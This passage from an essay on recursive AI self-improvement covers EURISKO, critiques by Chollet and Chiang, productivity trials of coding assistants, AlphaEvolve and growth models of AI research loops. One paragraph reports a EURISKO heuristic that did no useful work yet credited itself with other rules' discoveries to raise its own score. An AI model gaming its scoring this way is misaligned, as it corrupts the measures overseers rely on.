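Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about AM, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s. AM explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding interesting things to investigate. It started from simple ideas about sets and reached prime numbers, but then it stopped making discoveries. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalled that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem imminent, but that no automated super-mathematicians appeared.

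*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, explains that AM opened up new fields but could not find powerful new heuristics suited to them. AM had to explore prime numbers with rules Lenat had written for simpler things. So Lenat built a successor that could work on its heuristics as well as its subject, and described it in *EURISKO*, a paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

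EURISKO stored all its knowledge in a common format. The journalist George Johnson compared each concept to a box with labelled slots. The box for "Energy Gun" had a slot listing the broader categories it belonged to, such as weapons for attack and for defence. Heuristics had boxes too, so a heuristic could rewrite another's slots or its own. According to Yudkowsky, the program started with a heuristic to investigate extreme cases and moved on to one to investigate cases close to extremes.

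EURISKO achieved some striking results that were not in the instructions people had given it. Lenat entered it in the 1981 national tournament of Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. It won that year and again the next, after the organisers had changed the rules. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, describes three experiments that used the program to invent three-dimensional electronic devices and produced some novel designs and design rules.

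EURISKO also had a good deal of help from Lenat. While it tried out fleets in simulated battles, he read the results and steered it away from directions he thought hopeless. He later attributed the tournament win about 60% to himself and 40% to the program, and said that neither could have won alone.

Lenat also had to check how the program rated its heuristics. Each one had a score that rose when it led to something valuable. One new heuristic quickly reached the top. Lenat found that it did no useful work, but searched for other valuable discoveries and listed itself as one of their creators. A program that can rewrite any of its rules can also corrupt the scores it uses to decide which rules to keep.

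EURISKO's improvements to its own rules led to a few more improvements and then stopped. Lenat and Brown's study of AM suggests one reason. AM wrote its mathematical ideas as short programs in the language Lisp, and a small change to one of these quite often gave another sensible piece of mathematics. As the ideas became more complicated, the programs got longer and most small changes gave nonsense. Lenat designed EURISKO's slots to try to make small changes meaningful again, this time for heuristics. But when that notation also stopped yielding good ideas, EURISKO could not design a new one itself. Good's argument fails if the next step becomes harder faster than the program becomes better, as happened here.

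Yudkowsky thought EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. In one respect its self-improvement loop was tighter than anything in human history, because the program could change the rules it used to make changes. He believed it stalled because it made its changes blindly or mechanically, without the abstract understanding that lets a person rule out most possibilities at once. A mind that began with such understanding might keep improving.

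Lenat instead concluded that programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and he spent the following decades on Cyc, a project in which people wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found this plausible. If knowledge matters more than a program's design, an AI could not improve rapidly just by redesigning itself, because it would first have to acquire the knowledge.

One stalled program is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations, and outsiders had little chance to examine it. The 2009 forum post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* said that nobody had confirmed Lenat's results or, as far as the writer knew, even seriously tried. It also raised the possibility that the program's abilities had really been Lenat's. The modest lesson for both sides is that a program's access to its own rules does not make its feedback loop strong.

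Later AI gives some support to Lenat's explanation, but less to Hanson's view. Hanson expected programs to be able to use Cyc's carefully organised database well before they could learn from ordinary human writing, but language models did learn from ordinary writing. They needed an enormous amount of knowledge, much as Lenat had thought, but they acquired it in training runs of weeks or months, so knowledge can be the bottleneck even when it can be acquired quickly.

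### Chollet on the steady progress of science

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, used science as a larger test case in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), arguing that it already contains the loop Good imagined. Physicists worked out quantum theory, which led to lasers, which made new experiments in quantum physics possible. Mathematical notation, computers and the internet also came out of research and made researchers more productive. Chollet argued that if recursion alone led to an explosion, scientific progress should have exploded long ago.

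In Chollet's view, science has advanced at a roughly constant pace. He saw no greater progress in physics between 1950 and 2000 than in the half-century before, even though the number of researchers was doubling every 15 to 20 years and their computers were improving much faster. He suggested that the first people in a field pick the easy discoveries, that a larger field is harder to coordinate, and that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. More generally, he argued that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

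Chollet added that intelligence lies partly outside the brain, because people solve problems with language, books and institutions that others made over thousands of years. He concluded that no single brain could design something more intelligent than itself, and that a single AI could not do so either.

His claim that progress is linear is hard to verify, because there is no agreed unit for comparing relativity with the discoveries of 1975. But if he was right, progress per scientist was falling, since the pace stayed constant while the number of scientists grew. A loop that needs more and more staff to avoid slowing down is not self-sustaining, so his evidence counts against the break view for science as people have done it so far.

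Chollet's argument applies less clearly to AI researchers, because his explanations differ in how much they depend on people. Easy discoveries run out for people and AIs alike. Long training is a human problem, since every physicist has to start from arithmetic, while a company can train one AI system and copy it. Coordination is partly a human problem, because copies of an AI could exchange their complete notes, but someone or something would still have to decide which of a million results deserved attention.

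Yudkowsky answered at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published in December 2017 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked. He accepted that no mind could do well in every conceivable universe, but argued that the actual universe is regular, so a general ability to learn is useful almost everywhere in it. Human brains do far better than those of other primates in a huge range of settings, including many for which evolution never prepared them. In his view, civilisation alone cannot explain the difference, because a chimpanzee raised among people does not become a scientist.

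Two months earlier, he had drawn attention to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It started with only the rules and trained on no human games, yet after three days of playing against itself it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. This is a counterexample to the idea that a machine must always build on what civilisation has accumulated. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the rules are exact, a game is very easy to simulate, and the result shows without doubt which side played better. Few experiments in physics or medicine meet these conditions.

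Yudkowsky had already responded to the argument from science's steady pace in his 2008 posts. He argued that all of recorded history shows what happens when knowledge changes but brains stay the same. An AI that could improve its own methods of thinking would add a feedback loop that science has never had, so one could not simply extrapolate from the past pace. Chollet could reply that removing the human bottleneck would only expose the next one, perhaps computing power or the time that experiments take. Their essays could not settle this because neither writer estimated how much faster research would go if the researchers themselves improved and everything else stayed the same.

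### Chiang's compiler

The writer Ted Chiang returned to compilers in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, which *The New Yorker* published in March 2021. He compared Good's reasoning to the medieval proof that God must exist because a being that did not exist would not be perfect. He thought both arguments relied on a definition where they needed evidence.

Chiang then gave an optimising compiler as an example of a program that does improve itself. It speeds itself up once, but after that a person has to write a better compiler. Chiang saw no reason to expect an AI to avoid this limit.

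Yudkowsky had used the same example in 2008 and agreed about the compiler. He also considered how a compiler might get round the limit if it never had time to try all the optimisations it could find. Once it was faster, it could search further in the same time, so a second pass would produce something new. In his simplified version, the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, the second brings the total gain to 24%, the third to 24.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%. Each gain leads to another only a fifth as large, so *k* is 0.2 and the process dies out.

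The two writers therefore disagree only about whether an AI researcher resembles a compiler. One important difference is that a compiler must preserve the behaviour of the program it translates. If a compiled payroll program calculates wages by a cleverer formula that gives different results, the compiler has a bug. A compiler also leaves its own method unchanged when it translates itself, because that method is part of the behaviour it must preserve.

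A research system has the opposite job. Someone may ask it for a way to train a model to the same standard with less computing power. The request specifies how to judge an answer but doesn't contain the answer, and a method nobody had thought of would be a success. The agent in Karpathy's later "autoresearch" experiment worked like this. If such a system improves how its successor looks for ideas, the successor may find things the first system could not, so Chiang's reason for expecting the process to stop after one round no longer applies.

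That answers his claim that self-improvement must stop, but it gives no reason to think it will continue for long. EURISKO also produced rules that nobody had specified, and still stalled. New ideas keep a loop going only if enough of them are good and the system can identify the good ones before the search takes too much time and computing power. Timing a compiler takes a minute, but finding out whether a change in training produces a better researcher may take weeks on thousands of processors. Even then, the score may have measured the wrong thing, as it did with the heuristic that recorded itself as the source of other rules' discoveries.

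Chiang's second argument does not depend on compilers. He agreed that recursive improvement happens, but to civilisations rather than individuals. Someone working entirely alone may make one breakthrough but is unlikely to keep making them, so a single AI as clever as a person would add only one more person to the billions who already exist. This is a good objection to the lone machine in Good's paper, but a weaker one to a company that runs thousands of copies of a capable AI researcher, all of which can read what everyone else has published. Those copies would be closer to a scientific community than to one person working alone. No AI in 2021 was a good enough researcher to test how well they would do. Identical copies may share the same blind spots, and a thousand of them could easily have fewer different ideas than a thousand people.

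## 1998–2025: search engines, code completion and coding assistants

Good, Yudkowsky and Chiang argued about hypothetical machines. Over the same years, programmers began using search engines, which Karpathy counts as AI. A compiler translates decisions that a programmer has already made. A search engine helps earlier, when the programmer doesn't yet know which function to call or why a program fails. Before the web, programmers usually had to look up the answer in a manual or ask a colleague. After Google started in 1998, and more so after the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow opened in 2008, they could paste an error message into a search box and often find that someone had already solved the problem.

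### What programmers search for

Google's engineers also have a search engine for the company's own code. According to Abseil's *Code Search*, it began as a text-matching tool that used the ranking of a public code search engine. It later gained cross-references, which let engineers click a function's name to find its definition or every place that uses it.

*How Developers Search for Code* (Sadowski, Stolee and Elbaum, 2015) studied 27 Google developers, whose searches were logged for two weeks. A browser extension showed them a short questionnaire before some searches. The developers averaged five search sessions and 12 queries per weekday (the median was 6 queries), and a typical session lasted 90 seconds. About a third of the questionnaire answers described a search for example code, often to learn how to call a library. Another quarter came from people reading code to see what it did.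 Most of the rest were about where something was or why it was failing. Developers often searched code they already knew well.

The study had no comparison group, so it gives no estimate of how much faster search made developers. Its figures of five 90-second sessions a day come to roughly seven and a half minutes, or under 2% of an eight-hour day. A perfect, instant search tool would have saved these developers little more than that. The existing tool may already have saved them far more, because some questions could have taken hours to answer without it.

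In *10 Years Later* (Stolee, Welp and colleagues, 2025), the same three researchers and a new colleague checked whether AI had displaced code search. They examined 30 months of logs from over 100,000 users and found a steady average of about seven queries per user per working day from 2022 to 2024. They concluded that code search was still critical. But they also wrote that large language models were not part of developers' workflow at the time of the study, so the steady average is weak evidence on whether AI replaces search. Compared with 2015, fewer people were looking for examples and more were trying to understand code.

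### The loop inside a search engine

Google's original ranking method, PageRank, ranked a page highly if many other highly ranked pages linked to it. Search companies later added evidence from their users' clicks. If most people who search for a certain error message skip the first two results and click on the third, the company can take this as a sign that the third result is better and move it up. Later users then find the answer sooner, more people use the engine, and their clicks supply more evidence.

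The gains from this loop shrink quickly for any one query. If 30% of users click on a result, an estimate of that share from 100 searches has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. With 10,000 searches, the error falls to about 0.46 points, so a hundred times as much data makes the estimate ten times as precise. Once the company knows which result people prefer, further clicks add almost nothing, though it still has more to learn about rare and new queries.

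Clicks can also mislead. People click on the top result partly because it is at the top, so a ranking can generate clicks that seem to confirm it. Stolee and colleagues add that a click doesn't prove a search succeeded, and that a search may succeed without one.

Clicks change the order of search results but not the method that turns clicks into an order. Engineers have to improve that method, and they use search engines while they do it. A better search engine saves its own engineers time, and they spend some of that time improving it further. This loop is separate from the feedback from clicks, and it is the one that matters for recursive self-improvement in the loose sense. Engelbart would have called it bootstrapping. It could in principle improve anything the engineers work on, including AI models, but nobody seems to have measured its effect, and improving a tool that people use for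 a few minutes a day can save them little more time.

### Code completion and Copilot

Code editors had long completed function names by fixed rules. In *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, Tabachnyk and Nikolov (2022) reported that Google had combined such rules with a language model, trained on code, that suggested how to continue the current line. They compared more than 10,000 Google developers with a control group over three months, in eight programming languages. The time between one build or test and the next fell by 6%. Developers accepted between 25% and 34% of the suggestions (InfoQ, 2022), and accepted suggestions supplied about 3% of the characters in new code.

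In September 2022 Google withdrew its claim that developers also switched contexts less often, because it could not confirm that the effect was statistically significant.

The percentage reduction in coding time was twice the percentage of code that the model wrote, perhaps because a good suggestion also saves the programmer from looking something up. The share of code a machine writes is therefore a poor guide to the time it saves. Google later trained newer completion models on keystroke-by-keystroke records of its engineers' edits. As with a search engine, ordinary use of the tool produces the data for the next version.

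GitHub Copilot, which GitHub and OpenAI introduced in 2021, suggests whole functions as well as lines. In a randomised trial that Sida Peng and three colleagues reported in 2023, 95 professional programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and about half of them could use Copilot. Among those who finished, the programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for those without it. That is 56% less time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%), which means they worked more than twice as fast, not "56% faster" as people usually quote it.

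Two of the four researchers worked for GitHub and one for its owner, Microsoft, which is a reason to want an independent result, though it doesn't make this one wrong. The choice of task matters more, because a basic web server is unlike most software work and a model's training data probably includes many of them, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

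Google ran its own trial on a harder task. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex assignment similar to their usual work, with or without three AI features. They estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Engineers who spent more hours a day on code benefited more.

### METR's trial of 2025

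To measure real work instead of an exercise, Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour to work on projects they already knew. On average, a developer had contributed to the project for five years, and the project had over a million lines of code. The developers listed bugs to fix and features to add, each of which took two hours on average. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers defined their tasks before the flip, they could not make AI look productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

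When the developers could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Before starting, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks with AI actually took 19% longer, so a survey alone would have wrongly shown a speedup. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate than the developers', with economists expecting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers one of 38%.

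The researchers looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they probably used it where it didn't help. They knew their code so well that a model could add little. The projects were large and complex, and they relied on unwritten conventions that the models missed. The AI's output was often not good enough. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up what it produced. Screen recordings showed that they wrote less code and searched less for information when they had AI, but much of the time saved went to writing prompts, waiting and reviewing.

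The study had only sixteen participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the added time ran from 2% to 39%. The researchers warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time. A few months later, Karpathy complained that agents were of little help with nanochat. His experience fits the researchers' explanation, since he too was an expert writing unusual code that he understood thoroughly.

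In the tasks without AI, developers could still use search engines and any autocomplete that did not rely on a large language model. The researchers allowed search engines even though they knew that these sometimes use AI internally. They therefore measured the effect of the newest tools on people who kept all the older ones. They also showed that one can draw a usable line between AI assistants and earlier tools for an experiment, even if Karpathy is right that there is no natural one.

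### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reported the results in February 2026, along with reasons not to trust them. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

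Developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which caused problems for METR's study. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them by hand. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

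A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks on which it helps. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. The ten tasks then take 14 hours with AI and 20 without, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks on which AI helps, the saving measured on the remaining seven is only 11%.

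METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people who disliked working without AI. Developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and could not say how long either had taken.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than the raw figures, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR summarises the results more confidently, describing "material acceleration" from newer models. The caution in the February post fits the intervals better. A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), reweighted the data for different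 mixes of tasks and developers and estimated speed-ups of 5% to 25%, though its writer deliberately chose assumptions that favoured higher estimates.

METR has considered several other designs. It could pay more for short, intensive experiments, or give everyone the same fixed tasks, though this would be less realistic. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would leave less room for choosing tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. It would also have been hard to recruit FORTRAN programmers in 1965 to write half their programs in machine code, so developers' reluctance to give up a programming tool is new only in how quickly it arose.

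The table converts each change in time into uplift. A task that takes 20% less time gives an uplift of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25.

| Trial | People and work | Change in time | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabachnyk and Nikolov | Over 10,000 Google developers, everyday coding | −6% | 1.06 |
| Peng and colleagues | 95 programmers, one simple web server | −56% | 2.26 |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers, one complex task | −21% | 1.27 |
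| Becker and colleagues | 16 experts, their own projects | +19% | 0.84 |
| METR, returning developers | 10 experts, their own projects | −18% | 1.22 |
| METR, new developers | 47 developers, their own projects | −4% | 1.04 |

The figures don't rise steadily over time, even though the models improved a great deal between 2022 and 2025. They depended more on the kind of task and the person's knowledge of it than on the year. For comparison, FORTRAN cut the cost of a working instruction by about three-quarters.

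### Learned chip layout

AI has also begun to improve the machines and programs that train AI. Chip designers have to place a chip's large memory blocks before they fill in millions of smaller parts. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a program that learned to do this by trial and error. It placed one block at a time and received a score for each finished layout, based on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. They reported that, after practice on earlier chips, the program produced a layout in under six hours that matched or beat human experts' work. Google used such layouts in its TPUs, the chips on which it trains its AI models.

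Other researchers doubted that it beat the existing tools. A group inside Google wrote a critique that the company declined to publish. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego, which included the chip-design researcher Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the method as well as it could from public material. The team found that commercial software often did better, as did simulated annealing, a 1980s technique that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it runs. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. *Nature* reviewed the original paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

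Google's continued use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A feedback loop depends on the difference between the chip Google made and the one it would have made with the best alternative. If there is no difference, AI has contributed to its own hardware without speeding anything up. Even a clear win would have shortened only one stage of a process that takes years and includes manufacturing.

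### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a more general system. AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini language models to rewrite programs. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. The system then picks earlier versions from a database, prompts the models for changes, runs the results through the evaluator, and keeps the best correct ones for the next round.

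One target was a kernel, a small program that carries out a single operation on a chip. This one multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. It cuts them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the size. The developers used half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half to test the rule. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one human experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

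The second number is much smaller because the kernel takes up only a small part of the training time. Brooks's formula gives the size of that part. Running the kernel 1.23 times as fast cuts its own running time by about 19%. Since this shortened the whole training run by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the run. Even a kernel that needed no time at all would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%.

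The gain also comes only once. When Google trains the next model with the same tiling rule, it doesn't gain another 1%, just as recompiling an unchanged compiler gives no further speed. People have to find another piece of code worth improving. DeepMind reported that optimising a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. That may matter more than the 1%, since it frees engineers to look for the next target. AlphaEvolve's developers called the gains moderate and wrote that an improvement took months to return to the system as a better model.

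AlphaEvolve also found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU, though Google's ordinary chip-design software also found that simplification at a later stage. AlphaEvolve made a widely used kernel for language models about 32% faster by editing code that a compiler had already produced and optimised.

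By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google was using the system regularly in TPU design. In two days it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Jeff Dean called a new circuit an example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Gemini's improvement was only 1%, probably more because Google's engineers had already tuned their own code than because of the tool itself. DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time and did not indicate whether improvements were arriving faster than in 2025.

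People still had to specify what they wanted from AlphaEvolve, which was sometimes most of the work. DeepMind set up most of its experiments on over 50 open mathematical problems within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts worked with AlphaEvolve, describes months of effort to discover hidden constraints and find a score that led the system to valid solutions. Many research problems lack the exact measure of success that famous mathematical problems often have, and an automatic search will optimise whatever the evaluator measures. Google's cloud customers, who all got access to AlphaEvolve in July 2026, also have to provide a baseline algorithm and their goals (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

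### Which of these are better compilers?

Learned chip layout and most of AlphaEvolve's work at Google resemble a better compiler. A person decides what the chip or program must do, and the tool finds a more efficient way to do it. Unlike a compiler, which applies rules that people wrote, AlphaEvolve tries changes that nobody specified, though since the 1980s researchers have built programs that search for faster equivalent code. As with earlier tools, the economic effect is a single gain, limited by the share of the work that the improved part takes up.

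Coding assistants make some of the decisions that a request in ordinary English leaves open, so the developers in METR's trial had to review the output, whereas FORTRAN programmers seldom needed to read the machine code. In Brooks's terms, assistants do some of the essential work of programming, which compilers never did. But in the trials up to 2025, assistants often saved less time on this work than FORTRAN had saved on the accidental work, and they could be too unreliable to speed up an expert.

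AlphaEvolve's mathematical work is the furthest from a compiler. To find faster ways of multiplying matrices, it rewrote the search program, including its learning method and its definition of error. One result multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. On other problems, AlphaEvolve produced a series of search methods, each starting from the best solution so far. The early methods made large gains, and the later ones were suited to fine adjustments. AM could not adapt its methods in this way and kept exploring prime numbers with rules made for simpler things. AlphaEvolve's separate evaluator also made it harder for a useless method to receive undeserved credit, as one of EURISKO's heuristics had.

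Each of these improved search methods was specific to one problem, and the Gemini models that proposed them stayed the same throughout. To make AlphaEvolve better at proposing changes in general, Google had to train a better Gemini, which took months, many people and a great deal of computing power.

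## 2017–2026: growth models that say when a feedback loop sustains itself

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, treats AI as the latest stage of automation that began about two centuries ago. Engines took over muscle work, and computers later took over calculation and record-keeping. Yet income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year for well over a century. Anyone who predicts that AI will cause explosive growth has to explain why earlier automation didn't.

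Their explanation is that an economy needs many different tasks, and a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. As machines make a task cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Farming, for example, shrank from most of the economy to a few per cent of it. Tasks that are difficult to automate make up a growing share of costs, so overall growth comes to depend on work that is "essential and yet hard to improve".

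Brooks's formula gives a simple version of the argument. If the automated part of the work takes practically no time, output is 1/*e*, where *e* is the share that people still do. Brooks treated *e* as fixed, which put a ceiling on output. Aghion and his co-authors let machines keep taking over tasks. If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, *e* shrinks by 2% a year and output grows by about 2% a year. After a century people do only 13% of the original tasks, and growth is still 2%. This matches the continuum view, in which machines improve every year but growth doesn't accelerate.

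With other assumptions, the same economists get explosive growth. If machines do every task in production, people can invest the output in more machines, and each improvement in technology makes this investment pay off faster, so the growth rate keeps rising. Automating research can have a stronger effect, because new ideas raise output, output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. If this loop is strong enough, output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date, even if people still do part of the research.

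The three also put Good's argument into a single equation, which World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* summarises. In it, a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on its current capability. A single parameter, which researchers could try to measure, expresses the premise missing from Good's argument and determines whether growth fades towards zero or becomes infinite in finite time.

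### How quickly research gets harder

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tried to measure the difficulty in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided a field's rate of progress by its number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and skilled wages. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace held from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it took about 18 times as many researchers as at the start, so progress per researcher fell by almost 7% a year. They also found declines in agriculture and medicine, and a decline of about 5% a year across the American economy.

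The transistor count doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research effort than the one before. With a fixed research budget, the chip industry would have needed two years for its first doubling and almost seven for its tenth.

The 14% figure suggests that the feedback loop in chip design did not sustain itself, because the figure already includes any help researchers got from better design software. The history of chip design had left that question open.

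Later research has questioned how general the finding is. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Teresa Fort and four colleagues, who followed American firms for more than four decades. They looked separately at whether research spending still produces ideas and whether ideas still make firms grow. The distinction matters for national growth figures, because growth could be weak for reasons other than a shortage of ideas. It matters less for chips, because Bloom and his co-authors counted transistors directly.

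### The condition in plain algebra

Suppose a laboratory's staff and computing power are fixed, and its AI counts as twice as good when it needs half the computing power for the same performance. Each doubling affects the next in two ways.

- The better AI multiplies effective research input by 2^*a*.
- The easy ideas are gone, so the next doubling takes 2^*b* times as much work.

The time for a doubling is the work it needs divided by the research input per month. Each doubling therefore takes 2^*b* / 2^*a*, or 2^(*b* − *a*), times as long as the one before. If *a* is smaller than *b*, progress slows. If they are equal, the doubling time stays constant. If *a* is larger, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the loop sustains itself.

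In two illustrative cases, *b* is 0.5, so each doubling needs about 41% more work than the last. With a compiler-like tool, *a* is 0.05, so a tool twice as good raises research input by only 3.5%. With a strong research system, *a* is 0.7, so a system twice as good raises research input by 62%. Each doubling then takes about 1.37 times as long as the last with the tool, and about 0.87 times as long with the research system.

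| Doubling | Compiler-like tool (months) | Strong research system (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 16.4 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 22.4 | 9.1 |
| 4th | 30.6 | 7.9 |
| 5th | 41.8 | 6.9 |
| 10th | 199 | 3.4 |

Both tools are on one scale, with a threshold at *a* = *b* above which each doubling takes less time than the last and below which it takes more. Karpathy's view that the tools form a continuum and Patel's view that the growth is different in kind can therefore both be right. If *b* is 0.5, a 12-month doubling would be followed by one that takes two or three days longer at *a* = 0.49 and two or three days less at 0.51, a difference too small for any laboratory to detect.

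Taken literally, the right-hand column implies infinitely many doublings in 93 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than models of this kind suggest, because the time for one trip around the loop must approach zero. If no laboratory can train and test a new model in less than three months, the doublings in the table stop getting shorter at about the eleventh. Quality would then double every three months, which is extraordinarily fast but is steady exponential growth.

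The algebra also treats *a* and *b* as constants, though both can change. If people keep even a small share of the work, *a* falls towards zero under Brooks's formula as the AI improves. A new scientific idea could lower *b* by opening a field with many easy discoveries. The estimates of 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in what they assume about these changes.

### Returns to software research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated *b* for software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They considered a case where AI does all the research and engineering at an AI company while the number of chips stays the same. A simple argument then gives *a* = 1, because a company that makes its AI twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. The loop then sustains itself if *b* is below one, meaning that doubling the software's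 efficiency takes less than double the research effort.

To estimate this, they compared the speed of past software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of human researchers. They concluded that the feedback could well outweigh the rising difficulty. But researchers also got much faster computers over the period they studied. If some of the progress came from running larger experiments, more researchers alone would have achieved less, and *b* would be higher for a laboratory whose computing power stays fixed.

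In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff, wages and research computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, which measures how easily a company can use more of one in place of the other. If it is above one, enough AI researchers can compensate for a fixed supply of chips, but if it is below one, the supply of chips limits progress however many researchers there are.

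Their two specifications produced opposite results, with an elasticity of about 2.6 in one and close to zero in the other. The difference comes from how they measured computing power. The baseline counts raw computing power, which became much cheaper over the decade. The other counts experiments at the scale of the best current models, which became more expensive as those models grew. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a leading model needs a hundred times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs ten times more.

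If the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, that spending could support either conclusion. In the baseline, computing had become cheap, so one would expect its share to grow if it could stand in for researchers. In the other specification, computing had become expensive, and the companies presumably spent more on it because researchers could not replace it.

Which version is right depends on the research. An engineer can test a faster kernel on one chip, but someone with an idea for training larger models may learn little from trying it on a small one. Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's group of economists, who call their findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could randomly vary its teams' staff and computing power and compare the results. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would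 make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### The product of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) draw AI research as a network of arrows, each with an elasticity. One arrow runs from better algorithms to more capable models, and another runs from those models back to the discovery of better algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes a model 2% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%. The strength of the loop is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Existing algorithms also directly affect the search for new ones. If the elasticity of that effect is 0.3, the total is 0.9, which is below one, so growth gradually fades.

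This condition is equivalent to *a* > *b*, because the direct effect equals 1 − *b* and the loop through AI equals *a*. The loop's strength is a product, so one weak link can make the whole loop weak even if the others are strong. For example, if a model proposes excellent ideas but nobody has the computing power to test them, the loop's strength is close to zero.

The economists then roughly estimated *b*, using estimates that algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year and that staff and computing power had each been growing about as fast. On those figures, each doubling of efficiency takes a doubling of research effort, so *b* is about one. This puts Eth and Davidson's fully automated company, with *a* = 1, almost exactly on the threshold, where small errors in the data determine whether the loop appears to sustain itself.

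For today's laboratories, where people still do part of the work, the economists measured AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort, which works out at about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, Anthropic's research productivity would have to have risen by about 15% when its staff switched models.

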